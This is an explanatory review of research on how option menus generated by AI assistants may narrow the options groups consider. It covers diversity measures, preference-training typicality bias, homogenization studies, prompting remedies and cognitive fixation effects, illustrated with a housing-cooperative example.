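# AI-generated option menus and the narrowing of group deliberation

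## What an option menu is and how narrowing is measured

An option menu is a short list of possible courses of action that an AI assistant proposes to a group. Assistants usually respond with one when a group facing a decision asks what it could do. A menu takes almost no effort to obtain and may well include an option nobody in the group had thought of. It also shows everyone the same few options at once, sometimes before members have shared their own ideas. The concern is that this causes narrowing, which is a fall in the number or variety of options a group considers, or in the range of sources they come from, compared with the same group without the menu.

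Researchers studied related questions in brainstorming, surveys and management decisions long before AI assistants existed. More recently, they have put language models, the text-generating systems behind these assistants, into group experiments. Very few of those experiments compare an AI menu with no menu in an open-ended group decision. Most of the evidence is indirect, because it comes from studies of individuals instead of groups, human suggestions instead of AI ones, or choices among options that the experimenter fixed in advance.

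### From possibilities to a decision

Most laboratory studies of decision making give people their options. In everyday life, people usually have to generate their own, as Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) argue in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*. They define an option as a mental representation of a candidate for action, something a person could do and is considering. An option need not be feasible, so someone who thinks of visiting a museum tomorrow, unaware that it will be closed, has still generated one. A feasible action that nobody has thought of is not an option, so nobody will choose it.

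In an invented example, a housing cooperative of 12 members must decide what to do with an empty room. Privately, the members hold nine ideas: a guest room, a shared office, a playroom, a workshop, a bicycle store, a laundry, a library, a music room, and a rental to an outside tenant. Someone asks an AI assistant, which lists four options: a guest room, a shared office, a playroom, and a gym. The first three match members' ideas, and the gym is new. Three members want the workshop, which is not on the list.

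The cooperative makes its decision in stages. Members first generate options by remembering them, thinking them up, or reading the menu. The pool is all the distinct options the group has before it starts discarding any. In the next stage, the screen, the group compares its options and keeps a few. Members then discuss the remaining options and choose one. Real groups also return to earlier stages, and somebody may propose a new use just before the vote.

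A menu can act at any of these stages. It may change what members think of next (fixation) or shift their judgement of ideas already proposed (anchoring). Its simplest effect comes before either, when members have ideas but haven't yet voiced them. The pool contains only those of the nine ideas that someone mentions. If the chair reads out the four listed options and asks which the members prefer, the workshop may never enter the pool, even though nobody rejected it.

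### Choice architecture, and how menus reach groups

Choice architecture is the arrangement of the options people see, including which ones appear, how many, and in what order. It affects what people choose even when nobody forbids anything. The cooperative is still free to build a workshop after reading a menu that omits one. Shops arrange options through shelf space and search engines through rankings, and in both cases somebody has stocked or ranked a known set of things. According to Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, a language model instead composes its list when asked, with no catalogue behind it, and may give a different list if asked the same question a minute later. They call the result a generated set. So nobody decided to leave workshops off the cooperative's menu, and a second request might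 have produced a menu that included one.

Menus can reach a group through its ordinary chat. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (Jannach, Delić and colleagues, 2025) describes CHARM, a research framework for a chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or Telegram. On request, the bot summarises the items under discussion, recommends one, or assembles a choice set from items that members have already assessed positively. Such a choice set can leave out options that members never mentioned, but it starts from their own reactions, unlike the menu from the cooperative's assistant. Jannach and colleagues want the software to act as a facilitator that guides the discussion process without a vote and identifies members the group has not yet heard from. Their proposal is still largely a research agenda, and they observe that few group recommender systems are in real use.

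In the other common route, one member asks the model privately and only that member sees the answer. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 148 teams of three students designed products over a shared chat, and in most conditions each member could also query an assistant whose replies the others did not see. Only about a quarter of the assistant's output was shared in the team chat. A menu can therefore shape what one person argues for without the group knowing that there was a menu. Public consultations raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a council had a model condense residents' submissions into five proposals before a vote, most residents would see only those proposals, not the full set of submissions.

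### What groups do without a menu

Narrowing is measured by comparison with the same group working unaided, and unaided groups often consider few options. In *Surprising but true*, Nutt (1999) reconstructed 356 decisions by senior managers in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada by interviewing the people involved. The managers considered multiple options in fewer than 20 per cent of these decisions. In 223 cases they settled early on one solution, either a ready-made idea or a remedy inferred from analysing the problem, and considered no other. When they developed several options, 70 per cent of the decisions succeeded, compared with 56 per cent otherwise.

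That last comparison is weaker than it looks. Nutt counted a decision as successful if the organisation adopted it and kept it in use for two years, which is not quite the same as having chosen well. Managers were also not randomly assigned to consider alternatives, so those who did may have had more time or easier problems. The frequency is the more reliable finding, and it concerns human groups long before AI assistants.

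A smaller study, *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989), had similar results. Eisenhardt interviewed every member of the top team at eight microcomputer firms and recorded each distinct alternative that anyone mentioned. Even with this generous way of counting, none of the ten decisions involved more than four alternatives, and six involved only two. The slow teams considered two alternatives, while the fast teams mostly considered three or four and weighed them side by side, so a longer list did not evidently slow them down.

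A four-item menu is as long as the longest list any of those executive teams considered. But the menu alone doesn't show whether it narrowed the cooperative's discussion. If members would have voiced only three of their nine ideas on their own, a menu of four may well have given them more options to discuss. If someone would otherwise have gone round the table and written up all nine, reading out the menu instead would have cut the pool by more than half.

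### Five measures of narrowing

The simplest measure is the number of distinct options. It requires a rule for what counts as distinct, since "build parking outside the centre" and "build parking in non-central areas" are the same option in different words. In *Option generation in decision making*, Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015) had raters merge such pairs. The study's 141 students each worked alone on three practical problems.

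They also counted categories, the number of different parts of the problem that a person's options covered, which a raw count of options doesn't show. If we sort the cooperative's nine ideas into work, leisure, household services, hosting and income, the members' ideas cover all five categories, while the menu covers three because the gym and the playroom both count as leisure. A different sorting would give different numbers, so researchers should fix the categories before they see which condition an idea came from.

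Semantic spread replaces the human sorter with a calculation. A language model turns each idea into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and the researcher averages the distances between all pairs. With N ideas and vectors z scaled to length one, the formula in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) is

$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - z_i^{\mathsf{T}} z_j\right)$$

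An average pairwise distance of zero means that every idea has the same vector. The related Vendi score estimates how many effectively different ideas a set contains. Ten copies of one idea score 1, and ten wholly dissimilar ideas score 10. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) checked both measures against the judgements of five experts on which of two sets was more diverse. The Vendi score agreed with the experts in 87 per cent of comparisons and the average pairwise distance in 81 per cent.

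Those figures come from research proposals that AI agents wrote, so the style was fairly uniform. Comparing people with models is harder because their writing styles differ. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two examples. Two people used different words to suggest eating more fruit, and their ideas scored only 0.37 for similarity. A model suggested a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which are different products, but they scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. This measure makes human ideas look more varied than they really are, and model ideas look less varied. If a study relies on this measure alone to report that AI narrowed a pool, its finding is worth rechecking, preferably by sorting the ideas into categories.

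Unlike these measures, coverage reflects whose options are in the pool. It is the share of the options members held beforehand that appear on the menu. In the cooperative it is 3/9, or a third. The gym is not counted because no member held it beforehand. Coverage counts ideas rather than people, so the workshop counts for one ninth even though a quarter of the members want it. It is sensible to report both figures.

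Measuring coverage also requires recording the members' ideas before the menu arrives. Malthouse and colleagues faced the equivalent problem with brands, since an analyst who takes the list of relevant brands from the models' answers will never notice the missing ones. They therefore identified the competing brands mainly from market data, then gave six models the same short request 40 times each. L.L.Bean, a large outdoor clothing firm, appeared in none of the lists of hiking jackets. The models could evidently produce the name, because it appeared in 88.5 per cent of lists when the request used language from the firm's own marketing. The study concerns shopping by individuals, but two of its lessons apply to group menus. An option's absence from a menu does not show that the model lacks it, and because lists vary from one request to the next, coverage is better estimated from many menus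 than from one.

The fifth measure is survival, the share of members' own ideas that remain after screening. If the cooperative's shortlist were the guest room, the playroom and the gym, two of the members' nine ideas would have survived.

These measures diverged widely in an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who reconstructed each team's pool from the notes its members had written by the end of a 15-minute search stage. Teams without AI held 3.9 distinct ideas on average. Teams that could use the assistant during the search held 19.8, but only 1.3 of those were their own. Survival, the share of the pool carried into the final submission, was 32 per cent for teams without AI. It was 11 per cent for teams that got the assistant only after the search stage, although their pools were the same size and all their own work. The notes include only what people wrote down, so they may miss ideas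 that members only said or thought. The teams with AI also queried the assistant many times, under instructions to supply as many ideas as possible, so they saw much more than one short menu.

### One group and many groups

A menu can increase the variety of options within each group while reducing the variety between groups. Suppose ten cooperatives each have an empty room. Without an assistant, each discusses three uses for it, and if none overlap, the ten groups consider 30 in total. If they all consult the same assistant, receive the same four options and each add a different one of their own, every group discusses five uses, but the ten groups consider only 14 in total. Members would not notice the loss, because they see only their own group's list, which is longer.

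Within-group diversity is the difference among the options inside one group, and across-group diversity is the difference between the options of separate groups. A single average over all pairs of options hides this distinction. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature* computes spread for 50 ideas that a model produced from ten sets of papers, with five ideas per set. Only 100 of the 1,225 pairs of ideas, about 8 per cent, fall inside the same set, so the overall figure mostly reflects differences between sets. The paper therefore reports spread within sets separately.

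Both kinds of divergence appear in experiments with models alone. Chen and colleagues found that the ideas in a single discussion among AI agents could become more varied over successive rounds while the proposals from many separate discussions clustered together. Deng and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they gave each session of a model the persona of a different ordinary person. The sessions differed more from one another, but the ideas within each session became more alike.

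The evidence on human users so far concerns individuals working separately. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that AI help improved each person's work, but that diversity across people declined as more of them adopted it. The effect seems to depend on what the assistant supplies. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), writers who received ideas from a model produced the most uniform set of texts, while those who used it only to polish their own ideas produced texts about as varied as those of writers without AI. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the dispute over AI and creativity comes from confusing the novelty of a single work with the diversity of a population, and they do not regard the loss of diversity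 as inevitable.

The loss of variety across groups matters more for some purposes than for others. Ten cooperatives that each want a useful room can accept ten similar rooms, but similar rooms would not give a city the ten different experiments it hoped to learn from.

### Why fewer options can be good enough

A narrower pool of options does not always lead to a worse decision. When options vary in quality, the best of a large pool tends to be better than the best of a small one. If their quality is drawn independently from a normal distribution, the best of four is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.87. But a group benefits from the larger pool only if the options differ enough to count as separate draws, which four variations on a common room do not. The group must also be able to tell good options from bad, since a group that picks at random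 does no better with 20 options than with four.

Del Missier and colleagues directly tested whether people who list more ideas of their own choose a better one. Each student had six minutes to list ways of easing city parking, raising money for a children's charity or saving energy at home, and then picked the one they thought best. On two of the three problems, students who listed more options had a better top option. On a different pair of problems, the average quality of their other options tended to be lower. These two tendencies roughly offset each other. The correlation between the number of options and the quality of the one chosen was −0.01 for parking, 0.08 for fundraising and 0.14 for energy, none distinguishable from zero.

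The participants were students working alone, without AI, on hypothetical problems, and raters judged quality by how useful an option seemed in general. That standard is incomplete for the cooperative. An outside rater might well score the guest room above the workshop, but the members will use the room, and three of them know something no rater does about what they would do with a workshop.

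## Why the options a model proposes resemble one another

Language models often propose similar options, and the similarity takes three forms. Items on one list can resemble each other, so the group that reads it sees less variety. Lists that one model gives different users can overlap, which reduces variety across groups. Different companies' models can also propose much the same things, so a group that asks a second model may gain little.

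### How a model writes a list

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the request and the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process. Two settings, temperature and top-p, adjust the draw. A low temperature concentrates it on the most likely tokens, while a high one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Top-p removes the least likely tokens. At a top-p of 0.9, the software keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 90 per cent.

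The probabilities come first from pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Deng and colleagues contrast the trained model with a crowd of people, each of whom has a small and peculiar share of knowledge. A birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows seasonal migrations, and a software engineer one that turns workouts into a game. A model has learned from text by both kinds of people, but training merges that text into one distribution, and every user's list comes from it.

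Later items on a list also depend on the earlier ones, because the model predicts each token from everything it has already written. This makes exact repeats less likely, but later items can still follow the pattern of the first. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a list opens with a smart device that tracks progress and continues with other products that combine sensors and feedback. Similarly, a menu for the cooperative that opens with a bookable guest room might continue with a bookable office and a bookable playroom.

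### How preference training favours typical answers

After pre-training, developers usually have annotators rate or compare responses, then train the model to produce more responses like the ones annotators preferred. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators favour familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They looked for it in HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses to the same prompt, raters tended to prefer the response that was more probable under a base model, which is a model that has not yet been trained on human preferences.

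They then worked out what the bias does to a model. The reward for a response is its true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Training maximises this reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. Among responses that are equally useful, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

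Here π_ref is the base model's probability of giving response y to request x, and π* is the probability after training. If α is positive, γ exceeds 1, and training shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones.

Suppose the base model would answer the cooperative's question with a guest room 40 per cent of the time, a shared office 30 per cent, a playroom 20 per cent and a workshop 10 per cent. If all four are equally useful and γ is 3, cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 64, 27, 8 and 1 per cent. The workshop falls from one answer in ten to one in a hundred, even though the annotators had no bias against it. If each option were a single token, a top-p of 0.9 would then remove the playroom and the workshop, because the guest room and shared office already add up to 91 per cent.

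The exponent of 3 is only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates support the direction of the effect, but its size also depends on β. Other work also points to this stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that fine-tuning on example answers preserved diversity, while direct preference optimisation, a common way of training on preferences, reduced it. The training examples matter too. Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

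### Similarity within one list

A sharpened distribution reduces variety most when a user asks for one answer at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model can often describe the range of plausible answers when asked, yet returns much the same answer each time it must give just one. A list is closer to a description of the range, so it should contain more variety than the same number of answers requested separately.

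Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, found that ideas generated in long batches were much more varied than ideas generated in separate sessions. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for products that college students would buy for under $50, and measured diversity as the average pairwise distance between ideas. A sample of 100 ideas from batches of 100 scored 0.679, while 100 ideas that each came from a fresh session scored 0.452. To fill a long batch, the model has to go beyond its most typical answers. A four-item menu stops much earlier, so the score for long batches probably overstates the variety across many short menus.

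The same study compared models with people. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 50 MBA students had proposed products for the same brief. Average similarity was 0.22 among 200 of their ideas and 0.41 among 100 that GPT-4 produced from the same prompt. When the researchers had a model rephrase all the ideas, 80 per cent of the gap remained, so differences in writing style explain only a small part of it. Matching the variety of a whole class is a demanding standard for one model, but the comparison suits the cooperative fairly well, since its alternative to the menu is to ask 12 different people.

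A model's list may not look narrow compared with a single person's ideas. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models (2024)* compared people who generated ideas with ChatGPT and people who used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts for creative work. Each person's own ideas were about equally uniform with either tool, but ideas from different ChatGPT users had more in common than ideas from different card users.

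### Similarity between users of one model

Doshi and Hauser drew attention to this pattern in 2024 with an experiment on short stories. According to *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), writers who could see AI-generated plot ideas wrote stories that scored higher for creativity but resembled each other more than those written without such ideas. The stories became more alike across the group, although each writer may have benefited from the help.

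In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung. Each participant had submitted one idea for a task such as choosing a gift or repurposing a household item, working with or without ChatGPT. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. When the task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, only 6 per cent of ChatGPT users' ideas were unique, compared with 100 per cent of other participants' ideas. Nine participants independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to Axios' *Study* (2025).

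The 45 comparisons reuse data from one series of experiments, so they are not independent confirmations. One experiment showed no clear fall in diversity, perhaps because the task left little room for variety. Participants also tended to type similar prompts, so they probably caused some of the convergence themselves. Because each person submitted only one idea, the study cannot show whether any single list was narrow. Its finding is therefore much more relevant to the variety of ideas across the ten cooperatives that consult the same assistant than to the options any one of them receives.

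De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people creating with AI. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports an average effect of d = 0.334, meaning that average similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. If similarity scores with and without AI follow normal curves of equal spread, the average AI-assisted work is more like other people's than about 63 per cent of unassisted work is. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the effect was strongest in tasks that ask for solutions to a defined problem, such as improving public transport. Of the tasks studied, these are the most like drawing up an option menu.

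An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), estimated a much larger loss of diversity, 0.863 standard deviations. But it had only six observations on diversity and a confidence interval from 0.398 to 1.328, so the smaller estimate seems safer. Both estimates concern differences across users, and neither establishes that a group that reads a menu considers fewer options.

Repeated runs of one system do not always produce similar output. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using a dataset that 73 human research teams had already analysed. Over 20 runs, Codex chose methods about as varied as those of the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex did. The result may not apply to menus, because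 an agent exploring a dataset at length has a very different task from a chatbot offering four suggestions. But it is evidence against treating uniform output as a fixed property of language models.

### Similarity between different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sent 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, repeating each request 50 times. Within one model, the average similarity between responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

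Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures are less dramatic than they sound. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains even against this closer comparison.

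Counting ideas gives a clearer result. Among 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent compared it to a river. This does not settle whether models are more uniform than people, who have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use the responses as a baseline because they suspected language models had written most of them.

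According to Dolan, Wenger and Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people and found that the models' answers were significantly more alike than the people's. A typical test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, which is quite different from making a practical decision.

Models from different companies overlapped less in the product ideas collected by Terwiesch and colleagues. When they pooled ideas from four companies' models in equal parts, diversity was 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the students' 0.773. About three quarters of the pairs in such a pool contain ideas from two different models. Each model's own score implies that those pairs averaged about 0.77, so ideas from two companies' models differed roughly as much as two students' ideas did. How much models overlap therefore seems to depend on the task, and it would be unwise to assume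 either extreme for a group's menu.

### What similar options cost a group

The cost of similarity to a single group is easiest to see in a simple model. Let the quality of option i be

$$X_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right)$$

where Z₀ and all the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each option then has average quality μ and spread σ, and the qualities of any two options have correlation ρ. The term with Z₀ is common to all of them. If the whole menu consists of rooms that members would have to book, for instance, every option depends on whether members are willing to book rooms at all. This common part raises or lowers all the options together, so choosing among them gains nothing from it. Only the separate parts help, and the expected quality of the best of k options is

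$$E[\max_i X_i] = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;c_k$$

Here c_k is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal draws, which is 0.56 for two draws and 1.03 for four. The best of four options with a correlation of 0.75 is expected to be about 0.51σ above the average, slightly less than the 0.56σ for two independent options. A fifth correlated option would put the longer list slightly ahead. Even 20 options with that correlation reach only 0.93σ, less than the 1.03σ for four independent ones.

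The formula assumes that all the options have the same average quality and spread, that quality follows a normal distribution, that every pair has the same non-negative correlation, and that the group recognises the best option when it sees it. The correlation, ρ, is between the options' qualities, not their descriptions. Two rooms with similar descriptions can differ greatly in quality, so a text similarity of 0.75 does not imply a ρ of 0.75.

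When the alternative is people's own ideas, the most doubtful assumption is that average quality is equal. Terwiesch and colleagues asked college-age Americans how likely they would be to buy products proposed by GPT-4 and by students. Average purchase intent was 46.4 per cent for GPT-4's ideas and 40.4 per cent for the students' when both had the same prompt, and 49.3 per cent for GPT-4's when it also saw examples of good ideas. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best ideas among the 400. Under the formula, four options with a correlation of 0.75 beat four independent ones if their average quality is more than about half a standard deviation higher. A group that needs only one good option can therefore do well with a narrow list if its options are good enough for that group.

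### Ways of getting a more varied list

Terwiesch and colleagues also tested several remedies on the same product brief. The table gives their diversity scores. All the ideas come from GPT-4o except the students' ideas, those pooled from four models, and the bolder ideas, which an agent produced by revising an existing set.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Pool of four companies' models | 0.763 |
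| Random student personas | 0.757 |
| Model's solutions to problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| Random design constraints | 0.735 |
| Short drafts, revised to differ, then expanded | 0.698 |
| Plain request, in batches | 0.679 |
| Existing ideas, made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| One idea per fresh session | 0.452 |

A persona is a short description of a person, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, that tells the model whose point of view to take. Personas did very well here, but they do not always make ideas more varied. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study by Boussioux and colleagues of ideas for reusing and recycling materials, and found that random personas had made GPT-4's output more uniform. In the simplest condition, average similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.56.

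One reason may be that a model's ideas narrow within each session, as Deng and colleagues observed with personas. They counter this by asking the model for short titles, then telling it to make them more different, and then having it write them out in full. With ordinary personas added, this method produced more diverse ideas for fitness products than people did, on a measure that sorts ideas by meaning. They found the same pattern with the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. For a group, it is probably sensible to draw each option on the menu from a different persona.

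Asking by category is more direct. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, observe that "give me diverse answers" doesn't specify what should vary. A good request does, for example by asking for different strategies for a design problem or different perspectives for advice. For metaphors about time, this kind of prompt increased the spread of responses by a factor of 1.6 to 3.5, depending on the model. However, they measured the spread on a two-dimensional map, and such maps discard most of the variation between texts. The cooperative could ask for one use in each of five categories: work, leisure, household services, hosting and income. But somebody has to think of the categories first, and a use that fits none of them would still be missing.

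Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several responses together with their probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that in creative writing this produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly for a single response. Part of that gain comes from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as a plain request for a list, or worse. When GPT-4o gave ten answers to simple questions, the plain list covered 48 per cent of the possible answers and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 44 per cent.

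Quality can also suffer. In *Creative Priming* (2026), judged quality was lower than with direct requests, falling from 90.6 to 83.2 with GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 with GPT-5.4. The probabilities are meant to express how likely the model is to give each response, and *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) treats such figures as a rough filter that may be biased. If a menu listed "guest room, 0.25", members could easily mistake the number for the chance that a guest room would succeed.

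Asking a model to be more creative adds less variety than it seems to. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt across 12 topics and 15 models, including a request to avoid clichés and one to avoid whatever most models would produce. The responses became more varied on text-based measures, and the most common idea lost some of its share. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which was not statistically significant. Terwiesch and colleagues repeatedly asked for bolder ideas, but this backfired because many of the products converged on the same supposedly novel features, particularly scents.

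Raising the temperature also increases diversity only to a limited extent. Going from 0 to 1 raised GPT-4o's diversity score from 0.618 to 0.679, but higher settings often produced nonsense. Mixing models avoids the nonsense, although the pool of four scored only slightly above its most diverse member, GPT-4 Turbo, at 0.756. The main advantage of mixing is that a group doesn't need to know in advance which model gives the most varied options. The differences between models can be large. Although it is newer than GPT-4 Turbo, o3-mini scored just 0.495 and repeatedly proposed desk organisers.

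The remaining approach is to generate far more ideas than anyone will read and select from them. As Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest model idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. The largest of these distances fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Someone must also cut the thousand ideas down to a menu, and if a model does this by picking the most typical ones, most of the added variety will be lost.

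## How seeing a list changes the ideas people produce next

Even a varied menu can narrow a discussion, because reading it affects what members think of next. Suppose a member of the cooperative has been vaguely considering a music room. Reading "guest room, shared office, playroom, gym" might remind her of it, since a music room is also for leisure. Or it might keep her thinking about playrooms and gyms until the meeting moves on. Experiments have found both effects, mostly in people working alone who saw suggestions from other people or from the experimenters.

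### How a reminder can make other items harder to recall

The oldest evidence comes from memory research. When people study a list of words and then see part of it while trying to recall the rest, they usually recall fewer of the remaining words than people who see no reminder. Psychologists call this part-set cuing impairment, and Slamecka first documented it in 1968. *Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) combined 109 samples with 5,605 participants and found a medium-sized impairment that did not depend significantly on the number of cues. Some experiments have found it with as few as four cues, the length of the cooperative's menu.

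Similarly, a group recalling together remembers more than any one member would alone, but less than the combined answers of the same number of people working separately. Researchers call those separate people a nominal group, and brainstorming studies use the same comparison. According to *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (2018), a review of the memory research, the leading explanation is that each person's answers disrupt how the others search their memories.

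Psychologists have three main explanations for the impairment:

- **Blocking:** reading an item strengthens it in memory, so it keeps coming to mind when the person searches for something else.
- **Inhibition:** reading an item makes the person silently retrieve it, and this suppresses the memory of competing items.
- **Strategy disruption:** people have their own order for going through what they remember, and the list imposes a different one. A member who thinks of uses for the room by going through her neighbours one by one may lose her place when she reads the menu.

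Experiments can partly separate these explanations. If blocking were the only cause, showing people the first letters of a missing word should remove the impairment, but it usually persists. If the list only disrupts a strategy, the missing words should come back once the list is gone, which happens in some experiments but not in others. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* attributes the difference to how people learned the items. When they had linked the items closely together, recall recovered after the list was removed, which suggests disruption, but when the links were weak, the loss tended to last, which suggests inhibition.

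The arrangement of the cues also matters. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Part-set cuing effects in spatial memory*, had 35 students memorise model scenes, such as a zoo, each with 16 miniature figures. Without cues, the students could name 75 per cent of the eight target figures. This fell to 62 per cent when the other eight figures were shown as cues in a grid outside the scene. When the cues stood in their original places, the students named 78 per cent, about the same as without cues. They were also better at putting the missing figures back where they belonged. The same cues could hurt or help, depending on whether they matched the arrangement the students had learned.

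Reminders can also become useful with time. In one experiment in the 2018 review, cues reduced recall a few minutes after study but improved it after 48 hours, probably because they brought back the context in which people had learned the material. If the cooperative's members discussed the room months ago and have forgotten most of what they said, a menu might remind them of more than it blocks, though this extrapolates from studied material to options. People given the choice do not seem to want reminders straight away. In *Self-paced part-list cuing* (Wallner and Bäuml, 2021), students who could decide when to see the cues called them up relatively late in the recall period.

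### From remembered words to options

Members of a cooperative are drawing on general knowledge, not recalling a list they studied earlier, and the effect is less consistent for general knowledge. Pepe and colleagues describe experiments in which cues made it harder to recall celebrities' names, while two studies of US states had conflicting results. For some categories, cues even helped. Some evidence also suggests that cues interfere only with items from their own category. If so, seeing "gym" on the menu might make it harder to think of a music room but not of a laundry.

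*Part-set Cuing in Option Generation* (Del Missier and Terpini, 2009) provides the most direct evidence about options, from four experiments. In the first, people generated significantly fewer options when the experimenters showed them some options as cues. The second found the same effect in older adults. The results of the last two were compatible with inhibition, and Pepe and colleagues list this work among the studies in which performance did not recover after the cues were removed. If menus have the same effect, closing the chat window would not be enough to help people think of the options the menu left out.

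These experiments tested individuals with options that researchers supplied, so they do not show how much an AI menu would affect a group. Also, when people add fewer options of their own, the total may not shrink. Suppose a member would have thought of six uses for the room on her own, but adds only three after reading a menu of four. She now has seven options, one more than she would have had alone, although half of her own ideas are missing.

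Memory is only part of how people come up with options. In the study of 141 students described earlier, Del Missier and colleagues found that those who were good at inventing unusual uses for a brick, a stable or a tyre also listed more, and more varied, options for practical problems. This held after accounting for differences in memory and cognitive control. This is a correlation, but it suggests that someone who fails to remember an idea may still invent it.

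### Fixation on examples

A list can also shape the ideas people do produce. In experiments Jansson and Smith published in 1991, designers who saw an example solution tended to reuse its features, even ones the instructions had ruled out. Researchers call this design fixation. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition of it as restricted exploration of the possible designs because of an unconscious bias from prior experience, knowledge or assumptions. A fixated person may still have plenty of ideas. After reading about a bookable guest room, a member of the cooperative might propose five more uses, all of them bookable rooms.

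*Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) describes three experiments in which Kohn and Smith looked for the same tendency in brainstorming. Undergraduates spent 20 minutes at a computer listing ways to improve Texas A&M University. Half worked in groups of four and could read one another's ideas in a chat window. The others worked alone, and the researchers combined their lists afterwards to form nominal groups. The nominal groups produced more ideas and covered more categories.

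That result alone does not establish fixation, because reading a chat window also takes time and attention. So in the second experiment, Kohn and Smith paired each participant with a confederate, who posted between one and 20 typical ideas from the most popular categories, such as transportation and food. Participants who saw many of these produced about as many ideas overall, but their ideas were less novel and fell into fewer categories. They explored the popular categories in more depth and rarely reached the uncommon ones. Similarly, members of the cooperative who read the menu might suggest as many ideas as ever, but only for leisure, such as a cinema, a games room and a dance studio.

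The third experiment tested whether a break helps. Among participants who had seen typical ideas in the first half of the session, those who then spent five minutes on an unrelated task produced 86 per cent more ideas in the second half and explored 57 per cent more categories. The break made no difference to people who had not seen the ideas. This large benefit may not be reliable, because *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, a dissertation with a matching series of three experiments, describes its findings on breaks as mixed.

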